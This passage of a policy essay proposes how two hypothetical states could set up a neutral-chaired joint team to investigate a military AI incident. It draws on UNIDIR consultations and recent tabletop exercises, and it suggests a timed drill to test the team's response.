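The two governments should choose the chair in peacetime. Each could strike four names from a list of 12, leaving at least four that neither had rejected. The remaining candidates should come from different countries, so that a war like the one that drew in Qatar doesn't disqualify all of them. Switzerland or another intermediary could meanwhile carry messages between the two governments. Moeckli told Swissinfo that single mediators rarely handle complex peace processes any more.

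### What governments want, and what they have rehearsed

Governments seem more comfortable with a neutral party that hosts their talks than with one that examines their systems. In the 2025 consultations on military AI, participants told UNIDIR that structured, neutral and independent channels for dealing with states and industry were critical, and that mistrust could grow without them. Many states preferred UN processes for talks between governments. Few participants voted for outside review of AI systems they might buy. A joint team with a neutral chair therefore probably suits these preferences better than a panel of outsiders.

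Participants also described unequal access to technical expertise, data and infrastructure. If only A could afford engineers who understood the classifier, B's expert might have to accept explanations without being able to test them. The agreement could include a fund for the poorer side to hire its own specialist.

Exercises have begun to test who would contact whom in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes one in Geneva in February 2026, where diplomats, policy experts and technologists worked through a scenario on nuclear crisis communications. PECC (2026), a Pacific economic forum, describes another in the Chinese city of Dalian, where about 40 people from a dozen economies managed an imaginary AI failure that disrupted shipping. The Dalian scenario left out current disputes and named no technology provider, which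 probably made it easier for officials to attend. Because it dealt with trade, participants did not have to decide whether to retaliate.

A tabletop exercise in Geneva in July 2026, co-organised by Chatham House, came closer to the patrol boat case because it dealt with an AI-enabled regional incident. No results were publicly known by early December, so the exercise is not yet evidence for or against a neutral channel. An earlier Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), discusses how a crisis could lead to global coordination.

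A and B could learn more from an unannounced drill. One night a duty officer would report an imaginary shooting, and both navies would time how long it took to bring the chair, the two experts and a working computer to the quay. The earlier schedule allows 16 hours for this and another 20 for copying and comparing the records. If the team needed 30 hours to arrive, its preliminary finding would reach B's cabinet two hours after the deadline.
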